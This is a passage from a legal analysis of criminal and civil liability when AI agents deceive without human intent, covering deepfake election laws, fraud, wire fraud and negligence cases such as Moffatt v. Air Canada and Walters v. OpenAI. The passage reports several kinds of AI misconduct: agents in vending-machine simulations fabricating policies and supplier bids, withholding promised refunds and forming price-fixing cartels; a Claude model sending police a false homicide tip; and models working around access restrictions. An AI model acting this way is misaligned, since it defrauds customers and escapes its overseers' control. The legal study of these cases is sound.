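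Once the staff find the video, they know it is fake, and they commit the Minnesota offence if they repost or promote it to win votes, even though they had no part in making it. If they only leave it up, a court would have to decide whether that counts as disseminating. Minnesota also allows a depicted person to seek an injunction against anyone reasonably believed to be "in the course of violating" the law. The rival could give the campaign the required knowledge sooner by sending it proof that the meeting never took place, but many voters might have seen the video by then.

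In Maryland the campaign has a better initial defence. The act defines a deepfake as an item "intentionally created or manipulated" with AI or other digital technology to give a realistic but false depiction of a person. This requires only an intent to create, not the intent to deceive that Texas requires, but it raises the same question of whose intent counts. A prosecutor could argue that "intentionally" excludes only accidents, such as a corrupted file. The defence would answer that only people have intentions in criminal law and that no person intended to create this video.

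Even if the prosecutor won that argument, the state would still have to prove that the campaign intended to use the deepfake to influence voters. The campaign could not have intended this before it knew about the deepfake. Once it knew, leaving the video up might count as "use", which is a broad word. The state would also have to show harm to a voter or an intent to cause it. The act does not list damage to the rival's reputation as a harm, and it does not specify whether being misled is enough.

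Maryland's correction and removal powers probably would not help either. A false story about a bribe does not concern the time, place or manner of an election, so it is not election misinformation. If the agent had instead cloned the rival's voice to tell supporters that the vote had moved to Wednesday, the administrator would have to issue a correction at once and could seek the recording's removal, regardless of what the campaign knew. To recover its costs from the campaign, the board would need proof of recklessness or knowledge.

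### Why courts blocked the California and Hawaii laws

Hawaii's law would have fitted the bribery video better than either of these because it required only recklessness, not intent. A federal court struck it down in January 2026, five months after another had struck down California's. Both courts relied on *United States v. Alvarez*.

In that 2012 case, a member of a California water board had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and Congress had made such lies a crime. The US Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional. Four justices rejected the idea that speech loses First Amendment protection just because it is false. They accepted exceptions for a few traditional categories, including defamation and fraud, which typically involve actual harm to someone. If a law restricts other speech because of its content, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, the test that Texas failed in *Stafford*.

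California's AB 2839 covered media that someone had "intentionally" created or modified so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. It applied to fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and to some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such content could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the law restricted speech by content, speaker and viewpoint, the last because a fake that flattered a candidate was legal.

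Judge John Mendez then found that the law did not come within the exceptions for defamation or fraud, because it required only a likelihood of harm, not that anyone had relied on the fake or been injured. He agreed that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice. But he thought the state had less restrictive options. It could enforce existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright, pay for education about AI, or rely on fact-checking. As examples of fact-checking, the plaintiffs' expert cited X's Community Notes and the AI chatbot Grok, though chatbots are themselves a source of unintended deception.

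A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block election deepfakes. The same court struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, so that ruling does not depend on the First Amendment or on anyone's intent.

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii blocked the law after a challenge by a satirical website and Dawn O'Brien, a resident who wanted to post an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor. Judge Shanlyn Park objected that the law required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm. Hawaii's own expert conceded that better media literacy would make people less likely to believe deepfakes but said it would cost more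 than a ban, and Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a test based on a reasonable viewer would cover satire. Hawaii said that no reasonable person would mistake satire for fact. Park noted that people had repeatedly taken the Babylon Bee's articles for real news, so the law arguably covered them. Colloton's solution in Minnesota was that an explicit label takes a parody outside the definition. That does not help satirists who refuse to label their work because, as Mendez put it, a label "would kill the joke".

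Act 191 also exempted the developer of any technology used to make the deceptive media. The campaign in the bribery case might have been liable for recklessness, but the company that built its agent would not have been.

### Would an intent requirement have saved them?

Requiring intent to deceive would arguably have helped. The people who challenged these laws were mostly satirists, who do not intend to deceive. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* faults Act 191 for not properly considering satirists' interests. A law limited to people who mean to deceive would have left most satirists alone, without forcing them to use a label, and would have been closer to fraud law.

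However, Mendez rejected this argument. California had said that falsehoods meant to deceive and manipulate voters cause a harm that the law can recognise. At an earlier stage of *Kohls v. Bonta*, it had similarly defended AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Mendez answered that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough on its own, because *Alvarez* protects even some deliberate lies. Justice Breyer's separate opinion in *Alvarez* supports him, because Breyer read the medals statute as covering only people who knew their claim was false and intended others to believe it, and still voted to strike it down.

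On this view, California's law lacked a requirement of actual harm. Mendez suggested that the state could limit the law to false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them, to falsehoods about verifiable facts such as the date of the vote, or to lawsuits by candidates who have suffered injury. Because none of these limits depends on why someone made the content, a legislature could in principle use them in a law that covers unintended deception. It would still have to settle whether the First Amendment also requires some culpable mental state, a question that Minnesota's ban on nudification tools raises too.

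By this measure, Maryland's rules on voting information look fairly safe, since they concern the kind of verifiable fact that Mendez had in mind. Its deepfake offence is more vulnerable to challenge, though the satire exemption and the reference to harm should help. Minnesota's law is probably the weakest of the three. It does not require harm, and the only intent it requires is one that the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals dismissed in *Stafford* as the essence of political speech.

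Labelling laws are also open to constitutional challenge. Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, and a judge found that it restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

Axios reports that California and Hawaii have since turned to rules that are not limited to election deepfakes. Part of California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and requires disclosure that an image is AI-generated. That summer, Hawaii passed a law against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent.

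## Fraud and false-report offences when an AI agent lies

The judges who struck down the California and Hawaii election laws did not disturb fraud law, because the First Amendment does not protect lies told to obtain money. A prosecutor can therefore charge a lying seller without a dispute over political speech. But fraud depends even more on a guilty mind than most of the election statutes do, and researchers have recorded AI agents cheating simulated customers without being told to.

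### Vending machines run for profit

*Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) describes a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. In the study's commercial simulations, agents misrepresented product defects, fabricated company policies and coordinated prices. A working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School has the same findings, so the New York University study probably describes the same experiments.

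Soltes and Jung worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business settings. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), they put twenty commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals and could email them. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit, without telling them whether to follow legal or ethical rules.

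Some agents refused refunds by telling customers that a defect was normal product variation. Others cited company policies that did not exist. Three formed a price-fixing cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. The agents paid a fee of $2 a day and a charge for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review.

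Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, and Nair writes that the agents were "developing internal intent". But on the legal question, Soltes says only that the logs can sometimes be read as resembling *mens rea*, criminal law's term for a guilty mind.

Andon Labs' own benchmark, Vending-Bench, has a blunter prompt, which Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes as "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Opus 4.6 finished the year with an average of $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.16. It saved money partly by promising a customer a refund and never paying it, as described in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. If a human shopkeeper did this, a fraud charge would depend on whether he meant to pay when he made the promise.

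Later models have not steadily improved. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model behaved better and earned less, but it seemed to be avoiding punishment. It rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids.

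Nobody lost real money in these tests, and a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave worse than it would with real customers. The phrase "whatever it takes" also comes close to inviting misconduct. The results under the Harvard instructions are better evidence of unprompted lying, although they come from an order only to maximise profit, and most businesses would give a salesperson broader instructions.

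### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an AI model gave a false statement to a real police department. Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which its models had exploited software flaws and worked around access restrictions.

The company had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled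 "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the perpetrator, and invited the police to get in touch.

The notification went to a spam folder and the police did not investigate the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The authorities criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

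Pennsylvania's statute on false reports makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. An Anthropic employee who had typed the same message would have committed this offence. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so no other company could share the blame, but nobody there knew at the time that the tip existed. A prosecutor might call it reckless to let a model fill in forms on randomly chosen live websites, but this offence requires knowledge. The discovery in September does not complete the offence either, because the statute punishes giving the information, not failing to withdraw it. A more serious offence in the same statute requires an intent to implicate another person, which is even further from what happened.

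It is unclear whether the model was trying to mislead the police. It had to invent example tasks and carry them out, so it may have filled in the form with sample text, as a web developer might when testing an order page. The police would have received the same false lead either way.

### What a fraud case has to prove

The offence that US prosecutors would most naturally consider for a lying sales agent is wire fraud, a federal crime with a normal maximum of twenty years in prison. It has four main elements:

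- a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences, representations or promises;
- a material falsehood, meaning one capable of influencing the decision of the person who receives it;
- an intent to defraud, which generally means an intent to deceive someone in order to get their money or property;
- an interstate or foreign wire communication, such as an internet message, sent to carry out the scheme.

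The US Supreme Court explained in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that wire fraud does not require the victim to have believed the lie or lost anything. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the court added that the defendant need not have intended to cause the victim economic loss. So a person who devises a scheme to defraud and sends one message to carry it out has committed the crime even if the message fools nobody. If nobody had such a scheme, there is no wire fraud, even if a thousand customers were misled.

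A buyer can sue for damages in deceit, the corresponding civil claim. The buyer must prove a false statement of material fact, scienter (which here includes recklessness), an intention that the buyer rely on the statement, justified reliance and a resulting loss. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the leading English case, the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, a false statement is also fraudulent if the speaker lacks the confidence in it that they express or imply.

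Suppose an online shop sells refurbished laptops. It licenses a model from a developer and uses it as an agent in its website's chat window. The sales manager tells the agent to raise revenue and keep refunds down. The agent has access to stock records showing that the batteries are used, but it tells buyers they are new. When a buyer asks for a refund, the agent cites a nonexistent policy that excludes batteries. No human reads the conversations.

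The agent makes false and material statements over the internet, and they bring in money, so only the mental element of fraud is difficult to establish.

The developer is the least likely defendant. It collects a fee for the use of its model and knows nothing about the laptops. It may well know that its model sometimes deceives, but a general awareness that some customers' agents will lie is not a scheme to take these buyers' money. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to "manipulate or deceive other participants" when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. A published warning like this also moves some of the risk to the deployer, which can no longer plead that nobody could have known the model might deceive.

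The sales manager, who was the agent's user, wanted revenue and fewer refunds, which are ordinary goals for the job. If the manager had told the agent to describe the batteries as new, knowing they were used, both the manager and the shop could be guilty. The manager gave no such instruction, and neither knowingly made a false statement nor planned one.

As deployer, the shop is in the weakest position of the three because it received the money and wanted customers to believe what the agent told them. Wanting them to believe it comes close to satisfying the third element of deceit. But a company has no mind of its own, so a prosecutor or a buyer's lawyer would have to find the missing state of mind elsewhere.

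### Borrowing an employee's intent

US federal courts attribute crimes to companies more readily than the English courts described earlier. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty through any employee, however junior, who commits an offence within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If one sales assistant reads the chats, realises the agent is lying about batteries and helps it carry on in order to meet a target, the shop may be guilty of wire fraud even if its written policies prohibit lying.

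This rule requires an employee who had the intent, and the shop has no such employee. A prosecutor might propose the AI agent, since it was doing a salesperson's job for the shop's benefit. Kolt (2026) finds the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, useful for understanding AI agents, because they raise familiar problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a computer program is an instrumentality of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A court that followed this would probably treat the statement about the batteries as the shop's own. It would not find a state of mind in the program, any more than in a telephone. To attribute intent to the program, the court would need one of the theories of machine intent that legal scholars have proposed, which are discussed later.

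### Pooling what the company knows

Perhaps nobody at the shop knew that the agent's statement was false, but several people together knew enough to work it out. A technician who tested the website saw the agent promise new batteries and assumed this was true. A warehouse worker knew that the batteries were used but had never looked at the chat window.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up employees' knowledge in this way. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports required by law. The court held that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, since a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among departments. The offence also had to be wilful, and the court allowed the jury to consider the bank's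 flagrant indifference to its reporting duties when deciding whether it was.

That case concerned a failure to obey a reporting rule, but other courts have been reluctant to use pooled knowledge to prove fraud. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain*, for example, the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but his estate agent, who did not, recommended it to the buyers. The trial judge, Devlin, refused to combine two innocent states of mind into a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The technician and the warehouse worker are in much the same position.

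Pooling also requires that some employee know each piece. If the technician had not read the chats either, the staff would know about the batteries but not what buyers were being told, which would be recorded only in the agent's logs. Anthropic's test logs contained the false police tip for ten weeks before anyone found it. A court would have to extend the *Bank of New England* rule considerably to hold that a company knows what is in files none of its employees has read.

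### Wilful blindness

A manager who suspects the truth and arranges not to learn it may count as knowing it. The US Supreme Court set out the test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), and courts also use it in criminal cases. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The second requirement makes the test stricter than the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge.

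If the shop's manager hears that the agent is probably lying about batteries and switches off the chat transcripts to avoid seeing the proof, both requirements are met. A manager who never suspected anything does not meet the first requirement. A manager who suspected but didn't read the transcripts, because there were 40,000 of them and only two staff, probably does not meet the second. The Supreme Court said explicitly that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

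When a company does not check what its AI agent says, the innocent explanation will often be believable. Kolt doubts that monitoring, a standard remedy for disloyal human agents, will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Companies also buy agents largely so that staff need not check every conversation. Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the managers who oversee the software responsible, on the assumption that they will supervise it. He adds that much of the promised efficiency is lost if a person has to approve each decision. A prosecutor would therefore need an email or a witness to show that the shop chose not to check the agent's conversations because of what it might find.

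Even then, wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge. To find intent to defraud, a jury would still have to infer that the manager wanted the sales that the lies produced, though that is a small inference to draw about someone who hid the evidence and kept the money.

### Recklessness about what the agent says

Recklessness would fit the facts better. If a manager has read about the vending-machine experiments, tells an agent to do whatever it takes and gives it control over refunds, the manager is aware of a serious risk that the agent will lie to someone. Several federal appeals courts let juries infer intent to defraud from reckless indifference to whether a statement is true, and recklessness alone is enough for deceit.

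However, in both cases the recklessness concerns the truth of a particular representation. The manager took a risk about the agent's behaviour in general and never considered the claim about the batteries. A Minnesota prosecutor would face the same difficulty over a deepfake that the campaign did not know existed.

A buyer suing for deceit can reply that *Derry v Peek* includes statements made "without belief in their truth", and that the shop had no belief about the batteries either way. By putting the agent on its website as a source of information, the shop also implied a confidence in its answers that it may not have had, which would fit the American formula. This is probably the best argument for holding a deployer liable in deceit when no employee was dishonest. But the House of Lords in *Derry* required proof of dishonesty, and it found for company directors who had honestly but wrongly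 believed that they would be allowed to run trams on steam power. A shop that honestly thought its agent was reliable could likewise expect to avoid liability for deceit and answer only for carelessness.

Krook proposes changing the law to make users strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, while keeping intent-based offences for those who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The manager's liability would then depend on how widely people know that profit-seeking agents lie, not on what the manager thought about the batteries.

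### Carrying on after the complaints

The position changes once the manager reads a buyer's message saying that the supposedly new battery is four years old. If the manager checks, finds that the agent has been making the same false claim to everyone, and leaves it running because sales are good, a jury could readily infer an intent to defraud. Texas's deepfake offence depends on intent when the content was created, but fraud law does not have this limitation. The agent makes a new statement to every new buyer, and each message can be a separate count of wire fraud. In a civil case, the shop may also have to correct what the agent told buyers who have not yet completed their purchase.

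Later knowledge doesn't make the earlier sales fraudulent. The manager also has a defence if he honestly tried to fix the problem, for example by adding an instruction that the agent didn't follow. A single complaint may look like an isolated mistake, so a prosecutor would want a series of complaints or an internal report.

More troublingly, the complaint has to reach a human. In the Harvard simulations, the agents that sold the products also handled the complaints, and learned to dismiss most of them. A shop organised like this could mislead buyers for months without any employee knowing enough to be guilty. Choosing this arrangement to keep staff ignorant would be evidence of wilful blindness, but saving money on customer service is an ordinary reason to choose it.

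### Coscia's decoys, and a tactic nobody asked for

Prosecutors have proved fraud by computer program when they could show what its owner intended. In 2011, the commodities trader Michael Coscia used two programs he had commissioned to place small and large orders on opposite sides of the market almost simultaneously. The large orders gave other traders a false impression of supply or demand and moved the price towards his small order. Once the small order was filled, the programs cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in the other direction.

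Congress outlawed spoofing in 2010. Under the statute, a trader spoofs by placing an order that he already intends to cancel before anyone fills it, as Stavin explains in *United States v. Michael Coscia*. Coscia argued that his orders were real, that anyone could have traded against them, and that traders cancel orders all the time. Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that Kenneth Ripple, one of the appeal judges, pointed to the programmer's testimony as critical. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, had told the jury that Coscia asked for a program that would act "[l]ike a decoy" and "pump" the market, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

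The programs' design and results also suggested that Coscia intended to cancel his large orders. The programs cancelled a large order after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone filled part of it, or once the small orders were complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence.

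A firm might instead train a trading agent by rewarding profit, and the agent might discover the same tactic for itself. Nobody would have asked the engineers for a decoy, so unlike Jeremiah Park, they could testify only that their employer wanted to make money. Nobody would have written the rule for cancelling large orders either, since it would exist only as a pattern in the trained model's behaviour. The trading record would look just as suspicious, but by itself it would show only what the agent did, not what any person intended. If the agent kept a log of its reasoning, the log might explain the large orders, but it would incriminate only the people who had read it.

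The remaining way to show intent is to infer it from continued use. Traders watch their results closely, and a firm would have difficulty denying an intent to cancel if it saw its agent cancel more than 99% of its large orders, understood why this made money and kept the agent running. The laptop shop's manager is in a similar position after the complaints. The inference is weaker if the tactic is one of thousands in a profitable system and nobody has noticed it.

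A vague instruction should not count as proof of innocence. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants, who were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the task to an AI system than when they had to do it themselves. They asked for cheating more often when they could set a broad goal or supply training examples without spelling out what the machine should do. Some people who type "maximise profit" may therefore be hoping that the system will cheat. A prosecutor who could prove that from their messages would have evidence close to the decoy testimony, but the instruction alone would not prove it, since honest managers type the same words.

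### The European test: misleading signals

The self-taught trading agent would be a much simpler case under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation. Under Article 12, an order to trade is market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. The article expressly covers algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and the cancelling of orders. It exempts a person who can establish a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice. It does not require that anyone intended to cancel the orders or to deceive other traders.

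A regulator could therefore act against the firm from the first misleading order, before anyone at the firm had understood the tactic. Someone must still have placed the order, but a firm that trades through its own agent could hardly deny placing it. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

The regulation still considers state of mind in some cases. If the agent spreads a false rumour about a company instead of placing misleading orders, the person who disseminates it must have known, or ought to have known, that it was false, which is essentially a negligence standard. A companion directive of 2014 requires member states to provide criminal penalties for serious market manipulation, but only when someone commits it intentionally. European law therefore reserves prison for people like Coscia, though a firm with no guilty employee can still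 face a very large fine.

This kind of test is easier to apply to trading on an exchange, which records every order and cancellation to a fraction of a second, than to a conversation about a laptop. Consumer-protection law still applies a similar test to sellers, as a later section explains.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of prosecutors

The US government has so far relied on existing criminal law. According to Nair, Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing federal criminal statutes against the misuse of AI, including "employing" AI agents to access data unlawfully. The order creates no separate category for agents, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*.

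Nair criticises the order for assuming that agents are tools in human hands. The word "employing" supports this reading, since it describes a person using an agent. The assumption would matter whatever word the drafters had chosen, because an executive order can change prosecutors' priorities but not the elements of a crime. Wire fraud still requires an intent to defraud. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, still requires that a person access a computer without authorisation intentionally or, in some provisions, knowingly. Nair also mentions a lawsuit over an AI browser agent and an online marketplace, in which the court did not accept that a user's authorisation passes automatically to the agent. That may make more of an agent's conduct unauthorised, but it does not show that anyone had the required intent.

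The order would make a prosecution in the laptop shop case more likely if the manager had told the agent to lie or had kept it running after the complaints, but it would make no difference for the months when nobody knew the agent was lying. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The police tip seems to be an example for the false-report offence, though a civil negligence claim would not require anyone to have known the tip was false.

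After Anthropic disclosed the tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, whose founding memorandum imposes no compliance obligations on companies, according to Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*. A senior official nevertheless wants the task force to ensure that companies exercise "vigorous internal controls".

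Prosecutors already ask about such controls when they assess a company's compliance programme. Haynes Boone's *Best Practices for Addressing the DOJ's Expectations for AI Risk Management* explains that since September 2024 they have asked whether the company monitors and tests its AI, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions. A shop that took months to notice its agent's lies would have a poor answer. But prosecutors use the answers to help decide whether to charge a company they suspect of an offence and what penalty to seek. Slow detection is not itself evidence that anyone intended to defraud the buyers.

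## Negligence tested: an airline's chatbot, a libel suit and an agent's hit piece

The laptop shop whose agent lied about batteries could escape both a fraud charge and a claim in deceit if all its staff were honest. The buyers would then argue that the shop had been careless. Negligence does not require anyone to have known that a statement was false, or even that it existed, so it avoids the problem that defeated most of the earlier claims. A tribunal in British Columbia and a court in the US state of Georgia have both applied negligence to a chatbot's false statement, with opposite results.

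### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver because his grandmother had just died in Ontario. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and the site's chatbot told him that a customer who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied within a week, and argued with the airline by email over the winter. In February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

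Moffatt took the claim to the province's small-claims tribunal. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as one for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant made it negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
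- The reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer created a duty of care. Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. News reports often say the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but that was Rivers's interpretation of its vaguer argument. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada's argument would have failed for a human clerk too, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of the job.

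The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly underpaid.)

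The case was small and became famous, but it is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt consulted it a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it may have been an older, scripted system whose mistake a person had typed in. Rivers also had no evidence of how the airline had built, tested or checked it. He found a lack of reasonable care mainly because the website contradicted itself, which comes close to inferring negligence from the error.

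Even so, the five elements fit the laptop buyers' case well. The shop sold to them directly, its stock records contradicted the agent, and they paid for new batteries and got used ones. The shop's best defence would be evidence of precautions, such as test conversations before the launch or weekly checks of a sample of chats, but nobody at the shop was reading the chats.

Only someone who believed the false statement and acted on it can bring this kind of claim. A person harmed by a false statement about them may never have believed it, and so would have to sue for defamation instead.

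### Knowledge for the famous, negligence for everyone else

In American libel law, the required level of fault depends on who is suing. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner, L. B. Sullivan, had won $500,000 from a jury over a newspaper advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that got several details wrong about events in Montgomery, Alabama. The US Supreme Court reversed the award and held that a public official who sues over a statement about official conduct must prove "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or acted with reckless disregard for whether it was; spite is irrelevant. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, and explained in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a reckless publisher is one who actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement.

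In *Sullivan*, the newspaper had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement. The Court held that this did not prove that the *Times* knew of the errors, because the guilty state of mind had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. Similarly, a public figure suing over an AI's false statement probably could not prove that the company knew it was false by pointing to a server log that no employee had read.

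In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), Elmer Gertz, a lawyer for the family of a young man killed by a Chicago policeman, sued a magazine that had falsely called him a communist. The Court let each state choose its own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as it required some fault. Most states chose negligence. Private plaintiffs who prove negligence can recover for actual injury, but they usually must prove actual malice to get punitive damages or damages presumed without proof of loss. *Gertz* would also be an obstacle to a state that wanted to make AI companies strictly liable for libel, at least where the statement concerned a matter of public interest.

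### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the chatbot falsely replied that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. The journalist did not publish the accusation. Walters sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, giving several reasons that would each have been enough on their own.

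The first was Cason's holding that a reasonable person in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. The journalist had seen disclaimers that ChatGPT's information might be incorrect. Because this finding depends heavily on who was reading, it would be much less useful to a defendant whose AI agent posted the same accusation on a public blog, where readers might see no warning and might not know that software had written it.

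Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's answer that she knew of no case in which a publisher was negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She wrote that such a rule would amount to strict liability, because no developer, however careful, could run a large language model without being liable for every error.

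OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) opens its statement of facts with a section headed "Walters Is a Nationally Known Public Figure", and Cason agreed that he was one. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, with clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI had known the statement was false or had been aware that it was probably spreading false information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he could not meet this higher standard because he had failed to show ordinary negligence. He also had not established that he had suffered any damage.

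Air Canada lost and OpenAI won largely because the losing side in each case lacked evidence. Air Canada did not show that it had taken any care, and Walters did not show what a careful developer would have done differently. Under Cason's reasoning, a better-prepared plaintiff could still win. A developer is not negligent just because it knows its product makes mistakes, but it may be if it ignores an inexpensive way to prevent them. If rival chatbots declined to summarise documents they could not open, for example, a plaintiff could ask why ChatGPT did not. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them.

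### Complaints that give the developer knowledge

*Walters* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts. Few of the other early suits have produced rulings on fault. One man sued Microsoft because its search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist, and in 2024 he had to take the case to private arbitration. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and the company settled in August 2025.

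Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its models had falsely accused him of sexual crimes and continued to do so after he complained. On 24 July 2026 Google lost its attempt to avoid the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). It must now defend the case, but it has not been found liable. If Starbuck's account is right, his complaints may supply what Walters lacked, because a company that has read a complaint about a specific falsehood can no longer claim it knew only that models make mistakes in general. Google may still reply that it cannot reliably stop a model from generating the same falsehood in new words, and a court would have to decide whether offering the model anyway is reckless.

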